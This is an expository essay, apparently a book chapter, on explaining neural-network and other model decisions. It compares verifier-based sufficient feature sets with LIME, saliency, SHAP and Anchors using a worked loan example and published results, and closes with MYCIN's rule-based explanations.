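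Good verifiers look at only a small fraction of the cases by using a method called branch and bound. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes it in detail. The verifier first computes a cautious lower limit on the winning class's lead over every rival. It gets this limit quickly by replacing each max(0, *z*) with a wider region that has straight edges. If the limit is positive, the real network's lead is positive too, and the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier picks one unit, splits the problem into the case where the unit's total is at least 0 and the case where it is below 0, and computes new limits for each. It also searches for counterexamples along the way.

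The problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every network. In practice users set a time limit, so the verifier may return "unknown" instead of "proved" or "refuted".

### Spending the lead

Some models make this much easier. The second applicant's total of 2.5 has to stay above 0. Losing the guarantor would lower it by 2, losing the job by 2 and losing the credit history by 1. If we start by freeing the feature with the smallest effect, the credit history, the total could fall to 1.5, which is too low to free another. So {guarantor, job} remains, and no smaller set is sufficient, because losing any two features would lower the total by at least 3.

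Bassan and colleagues use the same idea for neural additive models. Such a model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

*f*(*x*) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Each feature has a maximum drop, which is the furthest its own network's output can fall when the feature is freed. A verifier narrows the bounds on these drops, in parallel, until it can sort them. The program then uses binary search to find how many of the features with the smallest maximum drops it can free. With 1,000 features, this search takes about ten queries, compared with a thousand for the deletion algorithm, and the result is the *smallest* sufficient set. In the experiments of Bassan and colleagues, the program found smaller sets than general algorithms did, and found them faster.

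People usually interpret additive models by looking at a curve for each feature, but this can mislead them. On a data set of home-loan applications, someone reading the curves might conclude that one feature alone guarantees a positive decision, even though small changes in two others can reverse it. A drawback of additive models is that one feature's effect on the total can't depend on another feature, so a guarantor can't count for more when the applicant has no job.

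In an ordinary network, the effects of freeing different features on the winning class's lead depend on each other, but a program can compute safe upper limits for them. FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, uses these limits to free many features at once. In one of their examples, the winning class leads one rival by 10 points and another by 20. Freeing the first feature reduces these leads by at most 2 and 8 points, respectively, the second by at most 7 and 4, and the third by at most 3 and 3. The program starts with the third feature because its maximum share of either lead, 30%, is the lowest. It then frees the first feature, and together the two reduce the leads by at most 5 and 11 points. Freeing the second as well could reduce the first lead by 12 points, more than the lead itself, so that feature stays fixed for now. After each round the program recomputes the limits, which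 become tighter because fewer features can still vary.

### How large the sets are, and how long they take

Researchers mostly test these methods on small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 1,024 pixels each. Almost all of these tests let a free pixel vary from its actual value by only a small amount ε, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness. The table gives averages.

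| Method and network | Images | ε | Pixels in explanation | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Palma and colleagues, 20 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues, 100 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues, 230,000 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.25 | 452 | 4 hours |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, small convolutional network | MNIST | 0.05 | 114 | 34 seconds |
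| Boumazouza and colleagues, small ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 548 | 32 minutes |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since a larger ε makes the guarantee harder to give, but the trend is clear enough. On the first small network, FaVeX, the algorithm of De Palma and colleagues, takes about a ninth as long as the plain deletion algorithm and returns sets of the same size. On the ResNet, exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME still had to keep more than half of each image, and about three quarters in a different configuration.

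For the network with 230,000 ReLUs, the explanations cover an average of 58% of the image, or 452 pixels, over three images. The verifier timed out after 60 seconds on each of these pixels, so none has been shown to be needed. A deletion algorithm must keep any feature that it can't prove safe to free. Each explanation is therefore sufficient, but some or even most of its pixels may be irrelevant.

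De Palma and colleagues propose keeping undecided features free during later queries, because counterexamples are easier to find when more features can vary. Their example is a nine-input network trained on breast cancer data. The ordinary algorithm keeps feature 6, for which it finds a counterexample, and features 7 and 9, on which the verifier times out. Under the new rule, feature 7 is marked "unknown" and stays free, and the verifier then also finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9.

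On the large digit network, this cuts the time to about 74 minutes. The average explanation has 457 pixels, 207 of which now have a counterexample. In the digit the paper shows, those pixels trace a change into another digit, which is much easier to interpret than a patch over most of the image. But I would be careful about calling such pixels necessary. Feature 8 was irrelevant under the ordinary definition and became decisive only because feature 7 could vary too, and feature 7 may not matter at all.

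Researchers have so far computed explanations with a proof of minimality only for ordinary networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs. Explanations are feasible for networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs if developers train them to be easy to verify and accept many undecided features. The mammogram network is well beyond that. A standard ResNet-18 has about 2.3 million ReLUs and takes 50,176 pixels as input, and the hospital's researchers had no reason to make the network easy to verify. De Palma and colleagues expect that verifiers would need substantial changes to handle text, where small continuous variations make little sense.

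### Rules about how features relate

An abductive explanation fixes features at exact values. This works for a yes-or-no feature like "has a guarantor", but much less well for a cholesterol level. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025), the abductive explanations for a network that predicts heart-attack risk leave only 38% of the 13 features free. A rule that fixes the other eight or so at one patient's exact readings will hardly ever apply to anyone else.

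Labbaf and colleagues look for rules that relate features to each other, such as a limit on cholesterol that depends on age. They use a theorem by the logician William Craig. If two statements *A* and *B* contradict each other, there is a statement, called an interpolant, that follows from *A*, contradicts *B*, and uses only terms that *A* and *B* share. Here *A* is the patient's data, and *B* is the claim that the network puts a patient in the other class. The interpolant is a condition on the inputs that the patient meets and that guarantees her class. Solvers can extract it from their proof that *A* and *B* are incompatible, so a single query is enough.

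For the heart-attack network, which has 50 hidden units, this took 0.04 seconds and gave about 51 equations or inequalities per patient. Removing the superfluous ones took another 17 seconds or so and left about four. That is short enough to read, though a single inequality can involve many features. For a digit network with 200 hidden units, a typical explanation had 209 conditions, and the same reduction didn't finish within the two-hour limit for 50 images.

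The method of Kolárik and colleagues makes this work for deeper networks. It reduces the number of cases by keeping chosen hidden units on the same side of 0 as for the given input, and it adds those restrictions to the explanation. In their toy network, the input (1, 1, 3) puts the first hidden unit above 0 and the second below. The restrictions are 2*x*₁ + *x*₃ > 0 and *x*₂ ≤ *x*₁ + *x*₃, and whenever both hold, the network chooses the first class. This explanation covers many more inputs than "*x*₁ = 1 and *x*₃ = 3", and it shows what the network compares.

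The method without such fixing never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers of 50 units. The new one produced explanations for networks with up to 14 layers, although some versions of it still ran out of time on the digits and photographs. The explanations take up tens or even hundreds of megabytes. All the weights of a 14-layer network of this kind would fit into about two megabytes of text, so an explanation can be many times longer than the model it explains. Kolárik and colleagues reply that people don't have to read it. Another program can use it to compute, in a few seconds, how far each pixel of a digit can darken without changing the class. The user then sees a useful picture of one altered digit that the rule covers, but not the rule itself.

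### Which inputs does the guarantee cover?

The size of a sufficient set depends on which inputs the phrase "for every *x*′" in its definition covers. If it covers all combinations of values, most of the images are random noise, and some of the applicants could never exist. The verifier then has to rule out changes of verdict that no real case would produce, so it keeps more features than necessary.

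Adding what we know about real cases can shorten an explanation. Suppose that every employer in town who offers a permanent job also acts as the employee's guarantor. Then everyone with a permanent job has a guarantor, and we can deduce our applicant's approval from her job alone. But the deduction now depends on a premise about the world, and fails for any employee whose employer refuses to act as guarantor. Nobody can write down the corresponding premise for photographs, because it would have to define a realistic photograph.

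Letting free features vary only within ε avoids most of the absurd inputs, but it weakens the conclusion. If the lender also used income, an explanation with an ε of 5% would not cover what happens if the applicant's income halves. And if the output stays the same even when all the inputs vary within ε, the empty set is sufficient, so the explanation of a very stable decision contains no features. Boumazouza and colleagues accept that there is no valid explanation in such cases, and they leave these images out of their averages. Whether a pixel belongs to an explanation therefore depends on the ε that the researcher chose.

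### What the customer receives

The result is a three-line derivation. The model approves every applicant with a guarantor and a permanent job; she has both; so the model approves her. This derivation meets the four requirements of the deductive ideal. It also passes the tests of generality and relevance, since anyone can grasp the rule and, for each feature in it, a counterexample shows that the feature is needed.

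For the digit network, the first line lists the brightness of 452 pixels and adds that the others may vary by up to a quarter of the full range. This rule covers infinitely many images, but they all look much like the original, and no reader could keep the rule in mind. It also fails on relevance wherever the verifier stopped without an answer. The heart-attack network's rule does better on both counts because it has only about four conditions, all necessary.

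The reader also has to take the first line on trust. The loan rule can be proved in one sentence, but the proof for a network is a long series of cases inside the solver. Like the proof of the four-colour theorem, it establishes a general statement without giving a reason that a person can follow. If the solver records the proof, a second program can check it, so the customer needn't rely on the lender's word, but the only answer to why those pixels are sufficient is still the list of cases.

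Contrastive explanations are much easier to check. Our applicant can confirm that she needed her guarantor by running the model once more with that answer changed. The ten lines of arithmetic that lead to −0.5 are the whole proof.

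## How far do feature-relevance scores fall short?

No solver can yet find a useful sufficient set for a network as large as the one that grades mammograms. People explaining such a model usually use feature relevance scores, which a program can estimate for almost any model. The best-known methods are LIME, gradient-based saliency and SHAP, which measure different things.

### LIME fits a weighted sum near the case

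LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, replaces the model with a simple weighted sum in the neighbourhood of one case. *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) describes its most popular version, which works roughly like this:

1. The program makes many altered copies of the case by changing some features at random.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
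3. It fits a weighted sum of the features to the model's outputs. The more a copy differs from the original, the less it counts.
4. It reports the coefficients of this sum as the scores.

The lender's total is already a weighted sum, so LIME would recover its weights exactly. The verdict is not, because the model approves anyone with at least two yes answers and refuses everyone else. Suppose LIME tries all eight sets of answers on our applicant's approval, and each changed answer multiplies a copy's influence by some factor. The scores then depend on the factor:

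| Factor per changed answer | Guarantor | Permanent job | No credit history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | −0.32 |
| 1/9 | 0.82 | 0.82 | −0.18 |

With a factor of 1, her missing credit history counts against her as much as her job counts for her. As the factor approaches 0, the scores approach 1, 1 and 0, which matches her abductive explanation (the guarantor and the job). The lender's model doesn't determine which factor is right. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) found that such parameters heavily influence LIME's explanations.

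The weighted sum may also fit badly. *Proposed Guidelines* fitted one to a decision tree's predictions for credit-card customers who were late with their latest payment. The sum accounted for 73% of the variation in those predictions, even though the tree was simple enough to read directly.

### Saliency measures a slope

Gradient-based saliency measures the slope of the output for each input, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes very slightly. For the lender's total, the slopes are the weights, 2, 2 and 1, for every applicant. For the verdict, all three slopes are 0, because a tiny change in an answer can't push a total of 1.5 below 0. For an image classifier, a program computes the slope of the winning class's score with respect to every pixel in one backward pass and displays the slopes as a heat map.

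The slope can be 0 for a feature that matters a great deal. Suppose the lender also awards up to one point for income with the formula 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), where *x* is income in units of €50,000. An applicant who earns €100,000 gets the full point. The slope at *x* = 2 is 0 because earning slightly more or less would make no difference, so saliency gives her income a score of 0, even though she would lose the whole point if she had no income.

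A method called integrated gradients fixes this. It averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline, here zero income, to the actual value, and multiplies that average by the path's length. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so income scores ½ × 2 = 1. But the user has to choose the baseline, and with a baseline of €50,000 the score is 0 again.

### SHAP averages over orders

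SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the model's features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output.

Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output over all inputs that share the applicant's values for the features in *S*. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

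φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*))

where the sum covers every set *S* of features that doesn't contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The fraction with the factorials has a simple meaning. If we reveal the applicant's answers one at a time in a random order, it is the probability that the answers in *S* are exactly those that come before *i*. So the Shapley value is the average change in *v* when we reveal feature *i*.

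In the loan example, we treat all eight sets of answers as equally likely and count "approve" as 1 and "refuse" as 0. The model approves four of the eight, so the average starts at 0.5. Once we know that an applicant has no credit history, the average falls to 0.25, because only one of the four remaining sets of answers leads to approval. The table shows how much each answer changes the average in each of the six possible orders.

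| Order of revealing | Guarantor | Permanent job | No credit history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| guarantor, job, history | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| guarantor, history, job | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| job, guarantor, history | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| job, history, guarantor | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| history, guarantor, job | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| history, job, guarantor | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Sum** | 2 | 2 | −1 |
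| **Sum divided by 6** | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

For the raw total, each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between her answer and the average answer of 0.5. This gives 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 for the guarantor, 1 for the job, and 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.5 for the credit history. The average total is 0, so the three values add up to her total of 1.5.

The number of sets in the formula doubles with each added feature, so for most models the SHAP software only estimates the values. It also normally averages over a sample of past cases instead of all possible ones, which can change the scores a lot. If 90% of the lender's past applicants had a guarantor, the guarantor's share of her total would fall from 1 to 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, even though the model and the applicant were the same.

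### Does the approval follow from the scores?

The scores 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6 summarise how the average output changes as her answers become known. Many outputs are compatible with such a summary, so the scores don't entail that the model approved her.

The deduction becomes valid if we add that the average output is 0.5 and that Shapley values always add up to the output minus the average. Then the output must be 0.5 + 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/6 = 1, which means "approve". But the program had to run the model on her answers to compute the scores, so the premises already contain the verdict, as in the soap bubble example. The conclusion also doesn't depend on how the total is divided among the features, since scores of 0, 0 and 1/2 would give the same sum.

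The scores don't give a rule for other applicants either. The applicant with three yes answers is also approved and has a guarantor, but her three Shapley values are 1/6 each, so a guarantor isn't worth 1/3 for every approved applicant who has one.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

Our applicant's credit history belongs to no minimal sufficient set and no contrastive explanation, but its relevance score is −1/6. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if none of that prediction's abductive explanations include it. They argue that irrelevant features should score 0, and they found a case where the mismatch between score and relevance is much worse than in our loan example.

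Their example is a decision tree with four yes/no features. According to its table of outputs, the tree returns 1 exactly when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. The case to explain has all four features at 0, so the tree returns 0. Changing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone would change the output to 1, but feature 1 has no effect as long as the other three stay at 0. The only abductive explanation is therefore {2, 3, 4}.

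The Shapley value of feature 1 is nevertheless the largest. Only 3 of the 16 possible inputs give a 1, and all of them have feature 1 at 0, so revealing feature 1 first raises the average from 3/16 to 3/8. The formula multiplies this increase by 1/4. If one or two other features are already known, revealing feature 1 raises the average by 1/4, and there are six such sets, each with a factor of 1/12. If all three others are known, nothing changes. The sum is

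1/4 × 3/16 + 6 × 1/12 × 1/4 + 0 = 11/64 ≈ 0.172

Features 2, 3 and 4 score about −0.120 each. Someone who chose the feature with the largest absolute score would pick the one that makes no difference.

A defender of SHAP could answer that the sign of the score matters. Feature 1's score is positive because its value makes an output of 1 more likely on average, but the other features outweighed it. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that feature 1 plays no part in setting the output to 0 or in changing it. Both statements are correct. The score describes the output we should expect when we know only some of the features, while relevance concerns what the output depends on once all the features' values are fixed.

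Marques-Silva and Huang then went through all 65,534 functions of four yes/no features that don't always return the same output. They list seven ways in which Shapley values and relevance can part:

| Mismatch for a single input | Share of functions with at least one case |
| --- | --- |
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than 0 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% |
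| A relevant feature has a score of 0 | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant one doesn't | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, ignoring signs | 1.90% |
| An irrelevant and a relevant feature have scores with the same sign | 55.03% |
| The same, and the irrelevant feature's score is larger, ignoring signs | 11.65% |

These percentages make the more serious mismatches look more common than they are, because a function counts if any one of its 16 inputs shows the mismatch. An irrelevant feature ranked highest for only 1,664 of about a million inputs, or less than 0.2%. The functions were also drawn from a complete list, so they may not resemble those that training produces.

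In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) looked at models trained on six public data sets with 6 to 10 features each. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for between 3.1% and 59.4% of inputs. In one case, two irrelevant features were among the top three, above six relevant ones.

The same paper gives a three-feature function in which a relevant feature scores 0. In terms of the loan example, the function is a lender that looks at an applicant's salary if she is employed and at her savings if she is not. When an employed applicant with a good salary and good savings is approved, one minimal reason is that she is employed and has a good salary, and the other is that her salary and savings are both good. Employment is part of the first reason, but its Shapley value is 0. Revealing that she is employed raises the average by 1/4 if we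 know only her salary and lowers it by 1/4 if we know only her savings, and these effects cancel.

Both problems can occur together. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example where an irrelevant feature scores 0.083 and a relevant one scores 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that functions with these mismatches exist for every number of features above two or three.

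### John Jones's pills get a score

Shapley values would also restore the pills to the explanation of why John Jones didn't get pregnant, from which the deletion algorithm removed them. Suppose that half of all people are men, that half of each sex take birth-control pills, and that a woman's chance of pregnancy within a year is 80% without the pills and 1% with them. The average chance is about 20%. It drops to 0 if we learn that Jones is a man, and to 0.5% if we learn only that Jones takes the pills. Averaging each fact's effect over the two orders in which we could learn them gives scores of about −0.10 for both sex and the pills, with a difference of only half a percentage point.

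Salmon would have rejected giving the pills any credit, since he compared Jones only with other men. The Shapley formula averages that comparison with one among people in general, where the pills matter a lot.

### Anchors give a rule with exceptions

The inventors of LIME later proposed a method whose output looks much more like a premise. An anchor is a rule such as "if the applicant has a guarantor and a permanent job, the model approves". *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the idea, measures such a rule by its precision. In a simplified notation, the precision of a rule *A* for a case *x* is

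Precision(*A*) = P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* satisfies *A*)

where *f* is the model and *z* is a randomly altered version of the case. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that one can't generally compute this probability exactly, so the program estimates it from samples. *MAnchors* (2025) states the goal as the rule with the widest coverage whose precision reaches a chosen threshold with a chosen level of confidence.

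Among our eight equally likely sets of answers, "has a guarantor" has a precision of 0.75 and "has a guarantor and a permanent job" has a precision of 1. With a threshold of 0.95, the program would return the rule with both conditions, which is also her abductive explanation. With a threshold of 0.7, it would return a single-condition rule that has exceptions.

An anchor with exceptions is more like a statistical law in Hempel's inductive-statistical explanations than a premise that entails her approval. It has the same ambiguity, since she may also satisfy another rule that usually goes with refusal.

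### The pit viper and the toad

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) tests such rules with a solver. In its small example, a model sorts animals into seven classes. The model scores each class using one yes/no test and picks the class with the highest score. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile. The Anchors program explained this with the rule that an animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. (The data list the pit viper as toothless.) A toad also satisfies the rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

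The solver produced a rule that has no exceptions. It has six conditions instead of four: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. It includes legs and tail, which distinguish the pit viper from the toad, and leaves out hair and teeth, which the model never uses.

For the main test, Ignatiev and colleagues trained a set of boosted trees on each of five data sets. Boosted trees add up the scores of many small decision trees, here 50 per class. They explained the prediction for every distinct row of data and used the solver to check whether the features in the explanation were sufficient. Because LIME gives scores instead of a set, they took as many of its features as there were in a minimal sufficient set the solver had already found. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) added the results for SHAP. The table shows how often the features were insufficient.

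| Data set | Rows | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income of US adults | 5,579 | 61.3% | 70.7% | 80.5% |
| Loans from Lending Club | 4,414 | 24.0% | 17.0% | 3.0% |
| Reoffending in North Carolina | 3,696 | 94.1% | 85.9% | 99.4% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 778 | 71.9% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| German credit applications | 1,000 | 85.3% | 63.0% | 99.7% |

The Lending Club loans were probably easier because the model needed so little information about them. A minimal sufficient set contained 1.4 features on average for those loans, compared with 9 of the 21 features for the German credit data. An anchor for the German data contained only 2.2 features, and it was easier to read partly because it left out features that the prediction depended on.

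The test is strict because a single counterexample among all possible inputs was enough for an explanation to fail, even if no such applicant has ever existed. Anchors is designed to give only high precision. Ignatiev acknowledges that if only some inputs are relevant, a solver can take this into account.

It is fairer to judge Anchors by whether its rules are as precise as it estimates. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues checked this in 2019 with a program that estimates how many of the inputs covered by a rule get the same output. They used networks with two-valued weights and selected cases for which Anchors estimated a precision of about 0.99. According to Ignatiev's summary, the average precision over all inputs was 0.67 for the income data, 0.87 for the loans and 0.75 for reoffending in North Carolina. When they counted only inputs close to the original case, the figures were 0.81,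 0.92 and 0.80. The program's estimates can be far off in theory, but they are usually much more accurate in practice.

Anchors can also include unnecessary features in its explanations. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) tested the method on decision trees, where one can see which features the tree used for each case. Anchors' explanations often contained features that the tree had not used for that case.

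*Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (2021) generated artificial data for which the correct explanations were known in advance. The explanations from LIME and SHAP became worse as the data became more complex.

All these percentages come from software and small models from 2019 to 2022, and newer versions may do better. The mathematical counterexamples don't depend on the software, because they concern exact Shapley values.

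### One reason for two opposite decisions

*Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) tells a story about two friends who apply for a loan at the same bank. The bank refuses Clive and tells him that the reasons are his age, between 30 and 45, and his income, between 50,000 and 70,000. It approves Bessie and gives her the same reasons.

If a valid deduction showed that the first applicant's age and income were sufficient for approval, the bank's model would also have approved Clive, who had the same age and income. A list of the highest-scoring features gives no such guarantee, because it may leave out whatever distinguished the two applicants, perhaps Clive's debts.

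Marques-Silva and Ignatiev write that researchers have observed similar situations with a frequency of up to 99.7%. This appears to be the Anchors figure for the German credit data. If so, it is the share of explanations for which a solver found some *possible* applicant with the same reasons and the opposite outcome. The share of real customers who could meet such a person must be lower. Anchors should rarely produce such a pair if it draws its samples for both applicants from the same distribution. If at least 95% of the people covered by the rule get approved, at most 5% get refused, so the rule can pass the 95% threshold for only one of the two applicants.

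### The same score from opposite models

A customer who has been refused often wants to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that some popular scores can't reliably answer questions of this kind. Their theorems apply to methods whose scores add up to the output minus a baseline, and whose scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. If the model could be any function from a sufficiently rich class, as with neural networks, a user who has only the scores may do no better than random guessing.

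Even when a model has only one feature, that feature's Shapley value doesn't determine whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the model's output. Suppose a model uses only income, on a scale from 0 to 1, with all incomes equally likely. The Shapley value of an applicant's income is then the model's output for her minus its average output. If her income is 0.5, the model's output for her is 0.7, and the average is 0.5, then her score is 0.2. Now take a second model whose curve is the mirror image of the first, so that its output at an income of 0.3 equals the first model's output at 0.7. It has the same average and gives her the same output, so her score is again 0.2. But if the first curve rises at her income, the second falls there, so a slightly higher income would help her under one model and hurt her under the other.

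The theorems don't cover plain saliency, which reports the slope by definition. They also don't rule out a simple alternative that Bilodeau and co-authors recommend. Someone with access to the model can run it again with a higher income and see how the output changes, just as our applicant can check a contrastive explanation.

### Methods that disagree

The scores for our applicant's loan already differ from method to method, although the model has only four parameters:

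| Method | Guarantor | Permanent job | Credit history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope of the total | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Slope of the verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP for the total | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| SHAP for the verdict | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| LIME for the verdict (factor 1/4) | 0.68 | 0.68 | −0.32 |

None of these numbers is a mistake. The slope for credit history is positive because having a history helps, and the SHAP score is negative because she doesn't have one. But a customer who received two of these rows from two departments would reasonably think one was wrong. Most of the 25 data scientists Krishna and co-authors interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) said they often ran into disagreements between methods, and the field has no accepted way to settle them.

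Even a single method's scores can differ from the values they are meant to estimate. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's estimates with exact Shapley values for their six data sets. The models were small enough for exact calculation, and both calculations assumed that all inputs were equally likely. The software put the features in the correct order for only 113 of 3,200 inputs, or 3.5%. Ordering up to ten features completely correctly is a strict test, but for about 30% of the inputs, more than eight pairs of features, out of at most 45, were in the wrong order.

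### Scores that respect relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva suggest replacing Shapley values with a score that counts how often a feature appears in abductive explanations and gives more weight to small ones. Irrelevant features then always score 0. Computing this score requires listing all the abductive explanations, and the applicant with 24 yes answers had more than 2.7 million.

In 2024 Marques-Silva and several co-authors shifted the blame from Shapley's formula to the averages that SHAP puts into it. We can keep the formula but define *v*(*S*) as 1 if the features in *S* are sufficient for the verdict and 0 otherwise. For our applicant, only {guarantor, job} and the full set have a value of 1. If we reveal her answers one at a time, *v* changes from 0 to 1 once we know both the guarantor and the job. Whichever of the two comes later gets the credit. Each comes later in half of the orders,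 so the guarantor and the job score 1/2 each, and the remaining feature scores 0.

These scores agree with the logic of her case, but they are slower to compute than SHAP's because a program has to determine which sets are sufficient. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that this slowdown is hard to avoid. If a score is 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant, then computing the score also decides whether the feature is relevant. For one class of models on which ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute, deciding relevance is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast way to compute such a score.

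### What the scores are good for

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values for explaining models are "fundamentally flawed". This follows only if the values are supposed to measure relevance in their sense. Some early advocates did encourage that reading by promising that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of 0. The formula does give 0 to features that the model never uses. But the model does use our applicant's credit history, which would have decided the outcome if she had had only a guarantor or only a job.

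The exact values are correct answers to a question about averages. The model approves 25% of random applicants without a credit history, compared with 50% overall, and anyone can deduce this from its weights. The score of −1/6 also shows that her missing history counted against her, which her abductive explanation leaves out. A loan adviser might well want to tell her that if she lost her job, a credit history would be enough to get her approved again.

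The scores are also available where proofs aren't. *Shedding Light* notes that a version of SHAP for tree-based models can produce thousands of explanations very quickly, and describes approximate explanations like LIME's as probably good enough for most practical purposes. For large networks, approximate explanations may be the only ones available. But for the boosted trees of 2019, speed didn't justify leaving explanations unchecked. LIME took between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds per case, and the solver needed between 0.05 and 1.3 seconds to check an explanation. Repairing a bad one took less than half a second on four of the data sets and about eight seconds on the German credit data.

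Statisticians have long used summaries like feature-relevance scores. A regression coefficient or a difference between two averages accurately describes a population, but no competent statistician claims that an individual's outcome follows from it. Feature-relevance scores become misleading when a lender presents them as the reason for its decision about one applicant.

By the standard of the deductive ideal, they meet only the requirement that the explanation come to an end. They miss the other three:

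- **Every premise is stated.** A list of scores omits the model's rule, and it usually omits the cases over which the program averaged or the baseline it used.
- **Every step is valid.** The approval doesn't follow from the scores. With SHAP it follows once we add the average output, but then the premises already contain the verdict.
- **The last statement is what the question was about.** She asked why the model approved her, and the calculation ends with the average effect of each answer.

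## Can models be built so that each decision is a chain of rules?

Feature-relevance scores leave out the model's rule. A developer can avoid this by building the program from readable rules, so that a decision can be explained by listing the rules that led to it. The expert systems of the 1970s worked this way. One of the best known, Stanford's MYCIN, advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. Its several hundred if-then rules came from medical specialists rather than from fitting to data.

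### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN asked the doctor a series of questions, and the doctor could reply by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN displays the rule it is working on. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection also began outside the hospital, MYCIN uses the rule to conclude that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN displays the next rule, which uses the family to identify the organism.

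HOW traces the chain in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, MYCIN cites another rule. When he asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, the chain ends at a premise he supplied, so MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

The program could answer such questions because it recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried. When a rule failed, it also recorded which condition was not met, so it could explain why it had *not* reached a conclusion. The facility grew out of a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. The developers realised that doctors would also find the rules useful if they were in English.

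This comes close to the deductive ideal, but most of the rules don't make their conclusions certain. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria. The .8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the premises support the conclusion. MYCIN multiplied these factors along the chain, so a premise with a certainty of 0.8 and a rule with a factor of 0.9 gave a conclusion with a certainty of 0.72. From the rules and the doctor's answers, we can deduce the number MYCIN assigns to Neisseria, but not that the organism is Neisseria, just as Hempel couldn't deduce Jones's recovery from his treatment with penicillin.

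### Rules without their reasons

In the late 1970s William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students what specialists knew, through a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), Clancey reports his surprise at how little the explanations could do for a student. In MYCIN, WHY only meant "which rule needs this information, and what does that rule conclude?", but a student also wants to know why the rule is right.

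His main example is the rule that a doctor shouldn't prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, and people don't want black teeth. The rule base contained none of these reasons. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell when breaking it is justified, such as when a child's life depends on the drug.

Clancey found that doctors often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave slow and tentative answers. Their reasons could also be false. For example, students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Research has discredited that explanation, although it still works as a memory aid.

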